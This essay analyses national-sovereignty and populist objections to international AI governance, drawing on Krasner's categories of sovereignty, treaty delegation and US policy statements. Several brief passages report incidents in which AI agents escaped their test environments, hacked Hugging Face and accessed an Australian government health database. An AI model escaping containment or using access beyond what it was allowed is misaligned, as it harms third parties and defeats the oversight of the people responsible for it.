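# National sovereignty and anti-globalist opposition to international AI governance

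## Sovereignty and what international AI rules would ask of a state

Sovereignty-based opposition to international AI governance holds that authority over artificial intelligence should stay with nation states rather than pass to international bodies. Governments, political parties and constitutional lawyers hold versions of this view. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, presented the American version to the UN Security Council, rejecting "centralized control and global governance" of AI, as the Washington think tank CSIS recounts in *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. Supporters of global governance usually use the term to mean rules and institutions that apply to most or all states, while opponents often use it to mean centralized control by international bodies. The dispute is hard to judge without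 knowing which power a given agreement would transfer, and to whom.

Most of the argument concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Governments treat these models as a strategic technology that affects national power as well as commerce. Quartz (2026) listed the potential uses that worry both Washington and Beijing: strengthening armed forces, attacking power grids and financial systems, and upending employment. The United States restricts exports of some advanced AI chips to China, and Chinese authorities have discussed limiting foreign access to their own best models. Rules for frontier AI are therefore closer to arms control than to ordinary product regulation, and inspectors may need to see the information that a rival would most like to have.

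### The senses of sovereignty

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Sovereignty* defines the term as supreme authority within a territory. Authority here means a right to command, which is more than the power to coerce. Supremacy means that nobody inside the territory ranks higher. Externally, it means independence, so outsiders may not interfere in how the state governs.

A state can have supreme authority over some subjects and not others. Many members of the European Union govern their own defense but run trade and currency policy with EU institutions. The political theorist Alan James holds that a state either has sovereignty or lacks it. According to the encyclopedia, supremacy does not come in degrees, but the range of matters it covers can shrink or grow. On that account, a government that let an outside body rule on very large AI models would lose its supremacy on that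 subject and keep it on the rest.

In political argument the word covers several different things, and Stephen Krasner (2001), in *Rethinking the sovereign state model*, separated four of them.

International legal sovereignty means that states recognize one another as equals who can make agreements. The Dutch Treaty Database's entry for the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists Uruguay's signature beside those of the United States and the United Kingdom. Uruguay's AI industry is far smaller than theirs, but its signature has the same legal standing.

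Westphalian sovereignty is the exclusion of outside authority from a state's internal affairs. Krasner calls it "Vattelian", after the eighteenth-century jurist Emmerich de Vattel, because he thinks the 1648 Peace of Westphalia had almost nothing to do with it, though other scholars still defend 1648 as the founding moment. An international inspectorate that could enter a data center and halt a training run, the long computation that produces a model, would limit this kind of sovereignty, in Krasner's scheme even with the government's consent.

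Domestic sovereignty concerns the authorities inside a state and whether they can make others obey. The Trump administration exercised it in 2026 when it pressed the American developer Anthropic to disable two models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, worldwide. A hacking incident linked to China prompted the move, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*.

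Interdependence sovereignty is a state's ability to control what crosses its border, as distinct from its right to do so, which nobody disputes. Open-weight models make this control harder because anyone can download and run their files. The US government has been exploring limits on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Even if it has the right to impose such limits, it may struggle to keep the files out.

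A state can have one kind of sovereignty without the others. Krasner's example of recognition without autonomy is Cold War eastern Europe, where governments had seats in international institutions but took their domestic structures from Moscow. Somalia in the late 1990s could not regulate its borders, yet its Westphalian sovereignty stayed intact so long as no outsider tried to shape its domestic authority. States can also give up some of one kind to gain more of another. EU members used their legal power to make treaties when they set up a court whose authority reaches inside their own borders. An AI agreement could involve a similar exchange, for instance if a government accepted joint checks on chip shipments to gain more control over what enters and leaves its territory. Some lawyers regard making such a bargain as itself a sovereign act.

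Krasner also described four ways in which states lose autonomy. In a convention, a government binds its own conduct whatever others do, as with most human rights accords. In a contract, it gives something up only if others do the same. Unlike these, coercion and imposition leave at least one state worse off. In coercion, a stronger power makes credible threats, while in imposition the target is too weak to refuse. A promise to protect one's own citizens from abusive AI would be a convention. A mutual cap on the size of training runs would be a contract, and checking compliance would matter far more because each side's restraint depends on the other's.

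### Consent, delegation and binding force

States take on international obligations mainly by consenting to them, as Pavel (2025) observes in *The ethics of state consent to international law*. In *The Concept of International Delegation*, Bradley and Kelley (2008) distinguish commitment, in which a state consents to a rule, from delegation, in which at least two states empower an international body to decide or act on some matter.

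Parties to the Genocide Convention promise to prevent and punish genocide, and a separate article sends disputes between them to the International Court of Justice. Hathaway (2008) notes in *International Delegation and State Sovereignty* that many states ratified the treaty with a reservation against that article. A reservation lets a state join a treaty while excluding or changing the effect of some provisions for itself. These states accepted the duty to prevent and punish genocide but either rejected the court's jurisdiction over disputes or insisted that no case go to the court without their express consent.

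Bradley and Kelley use "delegation" broadly. They count eight kinds of delegated authority, from research and advice to lawmaking, and include bodies that can only recommend. Political objections usually concern a narrower kind, the power to make, interpret or enforce rules that bind a state. Koremenos (2008), in *When, What, and Why do States Choose to Delegate?*, used data from the United Nations Treaty Series and found some form of delegation in almost half of all international agreements. States most often delegated dispute settlement.

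It also matters who receives the power. Hooghe and Marks (2014), in *Delegation and pooling*, distinguish delegation, in which governments grant authority to an independent body, from pooling, in which they decide jointly. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, the conference of member states can decide matters of substance by a two-thirds majority, so a government has a vote but can be outvoted. It has no vote in the decisions of an independent secretariat or court.

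Unlike a declaration, a binding agreement creates obligations under international law. The International Law Commission, the UN's expert body for codifying international law, is working on how to distinguish the two. Its drafting committee's definition, which Fife presented in June (*Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*, 2026), covers written agreements that create no rights, obligations or other binding effects "as such". The committee chose those two words carefully, since a non-binding text may still matter in law, for example as evidence of how states understand a treaty they have already joined. It can also carry "significant moral and political incentives for compliance," according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Law and Agreements*.

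Whether an international agreement binds states is separate from whether it delegates tasks or powers to another body. Many extradition treaties bind two governments without giving a third party any power. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has the delegated task of assessing research but cannot order anyone to do anything. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is not binding and delegates nothing.

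Scholars disagree about which of these arrangements reduce sovereignty. Hathaway measures "sovereignty costs" by lost autonomy and concludes that an agreement without delegation imposes little or no such cost. The political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, whom she discusses, count even a different outcome on a single issue as a sovereignty cost. By their measure, every rule that changes a state's behavior imposes one, including a rule the state enforces alone.

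### The forums

Governments have held AI summits at Bletchley Park in Britain (2023), Seoul (2024), Paris (2025) and New Delhi (2026). The summits issue political declarations. Bradley and Kelley remark that leaders who gather to talk at G7 meetings have not granted the group any authority in advance, and the same is true of the AI summits.

The UN General Assembly approved two further bodies in August 2025: the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which assesses evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting for all member states that excludes military AI. The Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026, with the panel's first report available, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). It meets next in New York on May 3–4, 2027, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal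 Forum for AI Governance* (2026).

The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organization separate from the EU, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in Vilnius. The treaty delegates very little authority. It excludes national defense, lets parties exempt activities that protect their national security, and mostly leaves out research on systems not yet in use. Each party appoints its own overseers and reports periodically to a conference of the parties, which can make recommendations. Parties settle disputes through negotiation or other peaceful means they choose. By late October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU. The treaty enters into force only after five ratifications, at least three from Council of Europe members. The United States signed in 2024 but has not ratified.

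### A ladder of obligations

Possible AI obligations can be ranked roughly by how much authority they would take from a government, from a shared statement at the low end to an international body that can ban a model at the high end.

| Obligation | What the state keeps | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Shared statement | All its legal authority, including the freedom to change course | Some political room, since others can quote the text back at it |
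| Incident notification | Control of its developers and of its own response | The option of staying silent about certain accidents or attacks |
| Common standards | Enforcement and, if the standards are voluntary, the choice to depart from them | Some freedom to write different technical rules |
| Reporting of large training runs | The decision whether a run goes ahead | Secrecy about the existence and scale of the run |
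| Foreign inspection | The power to permit or stop the activity under inspection | The right to keep outsiders away from the sites covered |
| Limits on training | Enforcement at home, unless the treaty hands it over | The freedom to train, or let companies train, beyond the limit |
| International licensing body | Whatever vote, veto or right of exit the founding treaty leaves it | The final decision on whether a model may go ahead |

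How much an international AI rule restricts a state's sovereignty depends largely on its wording. A duty to notify other governments of AI incidents restricts sovereignty little if each government decides for itself what counts as an incident. It is more restrictive if the treaty defines the term, and still more so if an outside body can question a government that reports nothing.

Voluntary international standards can become harder to depart from after governments adopt them. Bradley and Kelley describe how this happened with the Codex Alimentarius, a set of international food standards that began as non-binding guidelines. A World Trade Organization agreement later turned them into presumptive rules, so a government that wanted stricter regulation had to produce scientific evidence of a risk. The EU lost a case over hormones in beef on this point. A trade agreement could do the same to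 a voluntary AI testing standard, and a state that had signed up to it as a guideline would then have to justify any departure from it.

Reporting and inspection are both forms of monitoring, and Bradley and Kelley place them on a scale from voluntary reports to mandatory visits. They also distinguish bodies that only collect and circulate information from those that can declare a state in breach. A body that keeps a register of large training runs could be either type. On-site inspection goes further because it brings foreign officials onto a state's territory. Under the Landmines Convention, a majority of the parties present and voting can authorize a fact-finding mission, and the state concerned must then, within some limits, open the areas and installations under its control to the mission. Data center inspectors with similar rights could see what a developer was doing, but could order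 it to stop only if the treaty also gave them that power.

Limits on training are now a practical policy question. In September 2026 the Center for American Progress, in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier*, urged the two governments to discuss them in their planned AI talks. A limit takes a real policy choice away from a state, but it need not require the state to delegate any authority. Two governments could agree on a cap, each enforce it at home, and monitor each other with their own intelligence services. The order of caps and inspection on the ladder is therefore debatable. A government that cares most about freedom of action will find a cap harder to accept than inspection, while one that cares most about keeping foreigners out may well prefer the cap.

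States would delegate to a licensing body the power to write detailed rules, judge individual cases and enforce its decisions. How much a state surrendered would depend on the legal effect of those decisions and the body's independence from its members, both of which Bradley and Kelley treat as variables. A body is less independent when it has a narrow mandate, voluntary funding, decisions by consensus and easy exit, and more independent when it has a vague mandate, its own income and no way for members to leave. Legal effect varies just as widely. Judgments of the International Court of Justice bind the parties to a case, but only the Security Council can enforce them, and it had never done so when Bradley and Kelley wrote.

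The same body can also constrain some members more than others. The United States has strong controls over the World Bank that most countries lack, and a large AI power would presumably seek something similar, perhaps a veto. The value of a veto would depend on whether training was allowed by default. If developers could train models freely until the body prohibited it, a government with a veto could block any prohibition aimed at its own companies. But if every developer needed a license first, the veto would not help, because another veto-holder could block the license.

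## The US government's case against global AI governance

Before 2025 the United States was one of the main sponsors of international statements on AI safety. The Biden administration signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023, in which governments acknowledged that frontier models could cause catastrophic harm, and it announced a US AI Safety Institute the same week. In March 2024 American diplomats led the effort to pass the first UN General Assembly resolution on AI, which was adopted without a vote. That December Secretary of State Antony Blinken warned the Security Council that AI could make cyberattacks more destructive and harder to trace, according to VOA's *Ensuring Artificial Intelligence Remains a Force for Good*. Kariuki, in *AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security*, thanked him on Britain's behalf for American leadership in AI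 governance. The policy that the Trump administration abandoned consisted of declarations, research and diplomacy, which carried little obligation and gave no outside body any power over American developers.

### From Paris to New York

Trump revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on AI on the day he took office. The order had required developers of the largest models to notify the government of training runs and share safety test results. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, complaining that national security had been used as cover for censorship and regulation. The center continued to test models for security risks, and also took on the diplomatic task of guarding American technology against burdensome regulation by foreign governments.

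Vice President JD Vance first set out the new position in full at the Paris summit in February 2025, where the United States declined to sign the closing statement. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, and warned that heavy regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He still called for international regulatory regimes, but ones that would foster AI rather than strangle it.

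The White House left the same opening in America's AI Action Plan of July 2025. The plan's third pillar, on diplomacy and security, lists the UN, the G7, the G20 and the International Telecommunication Union among the bodies that had proposed AI frameworks. The White House complained that too many of these efforts promoted burdensome regulation, vague codes of conduct or standards that Chinese companies had influenced. Its remedy was to have the State and Commerce Departments use the US position in these bodies to argue for rules friendlier to innovation. It also wanted allies to match US export controls and was prepared to use tariffs against those that undercut them, which comes close to what Krasner calls coercion. Two weeks later, Kratsios (2025), in *Remarks by Director Kratsios at the APEC Digital and AI Ministerial Meeting*, listed the first executive orders under the plan, including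 one to promote exports of complete American AI systems, from chips to applications.

Kratsios was blunter at the Security Council that September, when he rejected centralized control by international bodies and put his trust in "the independence and sovereignty of nations", according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025). He went further at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, saying that the administration rejected global governance of AI outright (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*), although the United States still endorsed the summit's declaration. He returned to the Security Council in September 2026, the week Trump attacked a "globalist scheme of control", and said that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as quoted in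 the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Over nineteen months, the objection had widened from bad rules to central control, and then to international dialogue that might lead to it.

### Rules made at home

Kratsios argued in New Delhi that AI governance has to serve the "particular needs and interests of particular people" and must therefore be local. In September 2026 he added a democratic argument, saying that the American people's representatives would make law for Americans and that other governments should do the same for their own people, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD'li yetkili, "süper yapay zekaya" yönelik küresel kontrol mekanizmasına karşı olduklarını belirtti*. His case assumes both that countries want different things from AI and that only officials answerable to a country's own voters have the standing to choose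 for it.

There is plenty of evidence for the first premise. *At the UN and in Washington, Leaders Clash on Approach to AI* (Hendrix, 2026) collected speeches from that month's General Assembly. Spain's prime minister called for strict regulation of "tecno-oligarcas", while Argentina's president, Javier Milei, warned that state control of AI would let governments limit what others create. Any common rule on state control of AI would override one of the two governments.

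The second premise is harder to defend when a model built under one country's laws harms people in another, who cannot vote out the officials overseeing the model's developer. The Center on International Cooperation describes how a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environments in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source models. On the day of Kratsios's second Council speech, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics.

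UN officials dispute that they are taking authority away from national governments. Amandeep Gill, the UN's technology envoy, responded to the 2025 American speech by saying that regulation stays with sovereign jurisdictions, according to NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*. He was right about the scientific panel and the annual dialogue that the General Assembly had just created. The argument from accountability is strong against an international licensing body, weaker against an inspectorate, and very weak against a panel of scientists.

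In American politics, moreover, "local" has meant national. Republican lawmakers tried in 2025 to bar the states from regulating AI for ten years. The Senate struck the ban from the budget bill, and Common Dreams notes that Representative Michael Baumgartner then introduced a bill for a temporary moratorium. In December 2025, Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. A believer in national sovereignty can defend these measures, since differing state rules may hamper a national industry. The measures are harder to reconcile with the appeal to particular people's needs, which presumably also differ between California and Texas.

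### Safety as a pretext

Kratsios also holds that an obsession with risk becomes an excuse for "bureaucratic management and centralization", which makes it more likely that someone will use AI for tyranny. The reasoning is roughly that the word "safety" can be stretched to cover many things, and that an authority charged with preventing harm must be able to see and judge what models produce, the same powers a censor needs. On this view, such an authority is more dangerous than most because AI is itself a tool for surveillance.

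Some support for this argument comes, unexpectedly, from Russia. At the 2025 meeting, the Russian delegate asked who would decide which uses of AI count as responsible, and predicted that a small group of mostly Western states would. The US and Russian governments both worry about who would set the rules, though they suspect different people. When the US government drafted the Action Plan, it had a concrete reason for this worry, because Chinese companies had tried to shape standards for facial recognition. Kratsios's example in New Delhi, nuclear power, is weaker. Fear did hold the industry back for decades, but national regulators and national politics slowed it far more than the International Atomic Energy Agency did.

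Calling safety a pretext implies that the danger is invented, or at least too small to justify the powers officials want. In 2025 Kratsios listed "so-called existential risk" among ideological fixations. A year later he spoke at the Council's first meeting devoted to safety risks from increasingly capable systems, weeks after agents had escaped from a leading developer's tests. These incidents made loss of control hard to dismiss as speculation, though they did not prove the gravest warnings right.

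Refusing public control also leaves power concentrated, in the hands of companies. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, told the Council in 2025 that people should not cede national sovereignty "to companies or the models they deploy". In September 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres similarly described a transfer of power from governments to a handful of corporations and individuals. The administration's support for open-source models partly answers this concern, because customers can run those models themselves. On the whole, the pretext argument is a good reason to give any international body a narrow mandate, but not to reject one altogether.

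### Incumbents and poorer countries

Vance told the Paris summit that when a massive incumbent asks for safety regulation, officials should consider whether it would benefit the public or the incumbent. Compliance costs a small firm about as much as a large one, so it burdens the small firm more. Large firms also have the staff to help write the rules.

Europe's data protection law, which Vance criticized in that speech, offers the best evidence. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked more than 27,000 websites and found that they used 15% fewer outside technology vendors for EU visitors the week after enforcement began. The websites tended to keep the biggest vendors, and concentration in that market rose by 17%. The overall effect had faded by the end of 2018, though it lasted in advertising. Skeptics could point to a more recent sign in September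 2026, when the heads of two leading AI companies addressed the Security Council. OpenAI's Sam Altman asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked for narrow agreements and systems of evaluation and verification, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

Whether a rule protects incumbents depends mostly on the threshold at which it applies. Europe's data protection law covers nearly every business that handles personal data, whereas a duty to report very large training runs would cover only the few companies that can afford them, not start-ups. Altman and Amodei may well see an advantage in common standards, but that does not show that the standards are a bad idea.

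Kratsios also said in New Delhi that a focus on speculative risks "isolates developing countries from full participation in the AI economy". Some leaders of these countries share the worry. Nigeria's vice president, Kashim Shettima, told the 2026 General Assembly that his country would not surrender its technological future to paranoia.

But in the same speech, Kratsios said developing countries are held back by a lack of money and technical skill, neither of which is caused by an international regulator. Algeria's foreign minister told the Council in 2025 that Africa has 18% of the world's people and 1% of its data storage and processing capacity, according to the United Nations' *'Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It'*. Panama's minister asked that day for an international regulatory framework, and Sierra Leone's wanted a global one because a few countries and companies held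 too much power over everyone else. The American financing for AI projects that Kratsios announced in New Delhi could help with these shortages, and it would help just as much if Washington also accepted some common rules.

### Rivals in international bodies

The administration's fourth argument is that international bodies let China shape rules that the United States would then have to accept. This argument assumes that China can build majorities in these bodies and that what they write eventually constrains someone.

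In his 2025 statement to the Council, Chinese Vice Minister Ma Zhaoxu promised developing countries 200 training programs on AI and the digital economy and repeated a proposal for a global AI cooperation organization. He also condemned the practice of "erecting high fences around a small yard", a reference to US export controls. Pakistan's defense minister praised a Chinese-led General Assembly resolution on AI capacity-building as a landmark. *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) treats this diplomacy as a sustained campaign and describes more of it at a UN meeting in May 2026.

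Evidence that China wants influence is not a reason for the United States to want less. The Action Plan itself recommended using the American position inside these bodies, and the 2024 resolution shows that Washington could win there. Rejecting their whole purpose leaves American diplomats with less to offer the governments that China is courting. Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, observed that Trump's call to leave AI "exactly where it is" contrasted even with Xi Jinping's position.

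The second assumption deserves more doubt than it usually gets. A body that can only make recommendations gives a rival a platform and some influence over terminology. Chinese influence would harm the United States much more in a body with the power to license models, or in a standards organization whose guidelines later acquire legal weight through trade law, as the Codex food standards did. The argument is therefore strongest against institutions that do not yet exist, and in those the voting rules would matter more than who attends.

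### Leadership as a safeguard

The US government's last argument is that the world is safer if the United States leads in AI, because whoever builds the best systems sets the technical defaults, and American law protects privacy and civil liberties. Kratsios told the Council in 2025 that the United States would hold its national security uses of AI to those legal standards. By this reasoning, rules that slowed American companies would give the lead to a government with no such limits.

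The American lead in AI was large when Kratsios described it in New Delhi. He said that the four largest American AI companies planned to spend nearly $700 billion on infrastructure in 2026, and that more than three-quarters of the billion people using the leading American platforms lived abroad. Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI*, a sympathetic account of his 2025 speech, takes its message to be that the United States will lead "in perpetuity".

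The argument depends on spending and market share producing safety, but they measure commercial success. Nonzero's *Trump's Dangerous AI Nationalism* lists dangers that a lead would do little to prevent, such as a pandemic caused by a bioweapon that someone abroad designed with AI. A race could add to the danger, since the country in second place would have a growing reason to cripple the leader's program before it finished. Being ahead also did not prevent the incidents of 2026, in which agents from a leading American company hacked Hugging Face and got into Australia's health database. American leadership may still be preferable to Chinese leadership for the reasons Kratsios gave about law and liberty, but those reasons don't settle what the leader owes to everyone else.

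### Control of AI, or control by outsiders

In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser 2026) reports that they stayed offline worldwide for 18 days. At the government's request, OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6. Lawfare's October 2026 analysis, *The Many Open Questions*, treats the outcome as de facto licensing. If so, Washington has taken a power from the top rung of the ladder, the final say on whether a model may go ahead.

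The administration has not used that power consistently. By autumn the White House was relying on an accord based on voluntary self-regulation. Self-regulation would need binding enforcement or federal oversight to work, according to the Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026). In early October the White House launched a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to protect American leadership and the public's interests. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, argued in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* that self-regulation could work but that safety and public trust would also require government involvement. The administration has kept its discretion to intervene and has avoided committing to rules about when it will.

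The administration's objection is therefore mainly to control by outsiders. If it opposed central control of AI on principle, it could not have taken two leading models off the market by administrative decision in June. Its defenders can fairly answer that sovereignty was always about who decides, and the June decision leaves the argument for local rule unaffected. The pretext argument is now weaker, because if broad safety powers invite abuse, they do so in Washington too. The usual reassurance is that courts and elections can correct a national government, but this applies poorly to export control, which Congress has exempted from most of the ordinary judicial review of agency decisions.

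A smaller part of the objection is to controlling AI at all. Three months after the withdrawal, Kratsios told the Security Council that there were no grounds for pausing AI development or confining the technology within new global structures. Careful drafting of an agreement might satisfy a government that fears foreign inspectors or a Chinese veto, but not one that opposes any limit on training, even one it would enforce itself.

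The US Commerce Department's June decision also cut off customers abroad who depended on Anthropic's two models and had no say in it. Kratsios had promised foreign buyers in New Delhi that American companies would build their AI infrastructure and "it's yours". The promise holds reasonably well for a data center, or for an open-source model that the buyer runs on its own machines, but it failed these customers. Both models were still offline on June 25, when Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg was in Washington urging partner countries to pursue "innovation sovereignty", as IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reported.

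## The populist case that AI governance is elite overreach

The administration's officials argue mainly about policy, such as who would write the rules and whether China would gain from them. Populist critics also object to the people involved. They claim that unelected UN officials, foundations and technology executives are using fear of catastrophe to take power that belongs to the public.

In *The Populist Zeitgeist* (2004), the political scientist Cas Mudde called populism a "thin-centred" ideology, meaning that it sets a pure people against a corrupt elite but borrows most of its other content from the nationalism, socialism or religion its followers already hold. Populism alone therefore doesn't determine who counts as the elite. Some American populists apply the label to people who want to restrain AI, and others apply it to people who build it. Anthropic's Dario Amodei builds AI and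 wants his industry to slow down, so both groups attack him.

### The "globalist scheme" speech

On September 22, 2026, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. He said he would not stifle something that will be bigger than the industrial revolution. *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address* (Kovac, 2026) also reports that he wanted to rename AI "super intelligence" because "artificial" makes it sound fake.

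In the same forum a year earlier, Trump had described globalism as a concept that compels successful developed nations to hurt themselves, according to The Signal's *Trump warns against globalist agendas in UN address, holds bilaterals* (2025). His examples then were migration and climate policy. The argument extends easily to AI because the United States is ahead, so a common limit on the largest training runs would bind American companies before almost anyone else's. Whether the limit would hurt the United States overall depends on what it would prevent, since Americans would also suffer from an AI-designed pathogen or an attack on the power grid. Brimmer (2025), a specialist in global governance at the Council on Foreign Relations, similarly objected that the earlier speech set aside the need for cooperation on problems no country can solve alone.

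The proposals before the UN that week were public and mostly modest, although the word "scheme" suggests a concealed plan for control. Earlier the same day, Secretary-General António Guterres had asked the leading AI countries to share information about emerging safety risks and called for a multilateral framework to manage them, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). Sharing information is one of the lighter obligations a country can accept. The leaders of more than 20 mostly European countries wanted binding safety measures for advanced AI. Neither Washington nor Beijing supported them, according to Roytburg's *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (2026).

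Trump told the Assembly that "we have to be careful" with AI and that the Justice Department would keep a close eye on it. But days earlier, he had called the existential threat a "hoax" on social media and written that the only safeguard AI needed was a "high IQ" president. In the same post, he claimed tremendous criminal and regulatory power over AI companies and singled out Amodei.

That post contains a crude theory of accountability. The public elects a president, the president oversees the companies, and no foreign official should interfere. This has an advantage over an international secretariat, because American voters can identify the person responsible. But they can't see what he decides about a particular model or on what evidence, and a president in his second term can't run for re-election.

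### Climate warnings as a precedent

Trump attributed the alarm about AI to "the very same people" who, he claimed, had once given humanity 12 years to live because of global warming. The argument is that experts and campaigners exaggerated one danger and demanded international control to deal with it, so the public should discount them when they warn of another.

The twelve-year figure comes from a 2018 report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which found that holding warming to 1.5 degrees Celsius would require global carbon dioxide emissions to fall by about 45% from 2010 levels by 2030. Some politicians and activists turned that date into a deadline for the end of the world, which the scientists had not predicted. Trump's further claim that "climate change" replaced "global warming" because the planet was cooling is false. But many people heard the exaggerated deadline,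 and it is reasonable for them to trust the next warning less.

Guterres has warned about both climate change and AI for years, but many of the others calling for limits on AI don't fit that description. In October 2025 the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed a call to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, and so did the right-wing broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, according to Reuters' *US right-wing media figures, tech pioneers call for superintelligent AI ban* (2025). Neither Bannon nor Beck became known as a climate campaigner. When Amodei published an essay on September 12, 2026, urging companies to improve their models more slowly, Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman supported him.

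The evidence for the two dangers also differs, which partly helps the skeptics. Climate scientists have more than a century of temperature measurements, while forecasts of an AI catastrophe rest on a few years of incidents and experiments, and on reasoning about systems that nobody has built yet. Someone could accept mainstream climate science and still doubt the gravest AI forecasts, or the reverse, so a bad prediction about the climate does little to settle a question about AI.

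### Thiel's one-world state

The investor Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and of the data-analysis company Palantir, makes a more developed version of the argument in religious language. In a June 2025 interview with Ross Douthat of *The New York Times*, he described how the Antichrist, the false savior of Christian prophecy, might come to rule the world today. He suggested that such a ruler would win support by talking constantly about existential risk and promising to stop it by stopping science, whereas an evil inventor would frighten people too much to succeed.

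Thiel grants that nuclear weapons and AI could bring disaster, but he concludes that the usual remedy, some form of world government, may be as bad. World government is proposed because no country can contain such technologies alone. To stop anyone from building a dangerous AI, it would have to control the world's computers and watch what people type into them. It would have no rival states, and its subjects would have nowhere to flee.

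The link Thiel draws between catastrophe and total surveillance has some support from Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who takes catastrophe very seriously. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) considered what would happen if a technology let small groups cause mass destruction cheaply. He concluded that civilization could protect itself only with extremely effective preventive policing and much stronger global governance, and he imagined a surveillance device that everyone would have to wear. He was describing what safety would require in such a world and did not recommend building the system now.

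The link is weaker for today's frontier AI. Training a leading model takes many thousands of specialized chips in data centers that draw as much power as a town, so a monitor could count chips and watch buildings without reading anybody's keystrokes. Two rival governments could monitor each other this way without a world state. This reply is weaker if training becomes possible on a handful of machines, because monitors would have to look in far more places. Much of the disagreement with Thiel is over how long dangerous training will require large data centers.

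Douthat raised with Thiel the more personal objection that a would-be world ruler might find Palantir's surveillance and military software very useful. Thiel answered that he obviously did not think that was what he was doing.

There has never been a global tyranny, so the claim that fear of technology leads to one cannot be tested directly. The history of institutions founded on such fear offers some indirect evidence. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which grew out of dread of nuclear war, is nearly seventy years old and still depends on governments to let its inspectors in and on the Security Council to act when they refuse.

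### Who pays, who drafts and who gains

Populists are right that private organizations draft some of the most ambitious proposals. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, drafted an international agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research, while leaving current applications available. Scher's *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025) proposes an international body to monitor development and enforce the bans. Nobody elected these researchers, and the proposed body would hold the kind of power that anti-globalists object to.

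A draft, however, has no authority until governments adopt it. National legislators often work from texts that outside groups write, and voters can hold the legislators responsible for the result. Any criticism of the drafters should be about how accountable their proposed institution would be after adoption.

Rich donors have also funded some of this work. The Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2025 call for a ban, had early backing from Musk and from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, according to Modern Diplomacy's *Bannon, Tech Icons Join Call to Halt Superintelligent AI Development* (2025). Musk now runs an AI company, which gives a suspicious reader some grounds for doubt. But if wealthy backing discredits a policy, it also discredits light regulation, which other rich people back. Technology billionaires persuaded Trump in May 2026 to back out of signing an executive order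 on AI, as Fortune (2026) reported, and executives have been funding campaign groups that target candidates who favor strict rules.

It is harder to say whether the companies would gain from the rules they request. European data protection law favored the largest vendors for a while, and a coordinated slowdown could do something similar for AI developers. Companies that agreed to slow down together would save money and the leaders would keep their places, which is why antitrust authorities distrust such agreements between competitors. But Amodei also asked for independent evaluators to have complete access to the leading companies, which someone trying to escape scrutiny would be unlikely to request. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, called the fears overblown, though he too has a commercial interest, since his customers would probably buy fewer chips during a slowdown.

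An executive who warns of extinction may be sincere or may want a regulatory advantage, and could easily be both. Evidence can't settle the question, though the timing of a warning can help a little. Musk said in a 2014 interview, quoted in Salon (2025), that with AI "we are summoning the demon." He had no AI company of his own to protect from competitors then, so he cannot have invented the fear for that purpose, although he may have found it useful since. When motives are unclear, it makes more sense to judge a proposal by the powers it would create and by who could take them away.

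### Populists against the AI companies

Bannon, who was Trump's chief strategist in his first term and now hosts the podcast *War Room*, agrees that an unaccountable elite is taking power through AI, but he means the AI companies. On his show in 2025 he called Amodei, Musk and Altman horsemen of the apocalypse. In May 2026 he and more than 60 other Trump allies asked the president for stricter control of the most powerful models, in a letter that Axios' *Scoop* (2026) published. They complained of "unelected elites" experimenting on the public without safeguards, much as anti-globalists commonly complain about UN officials.

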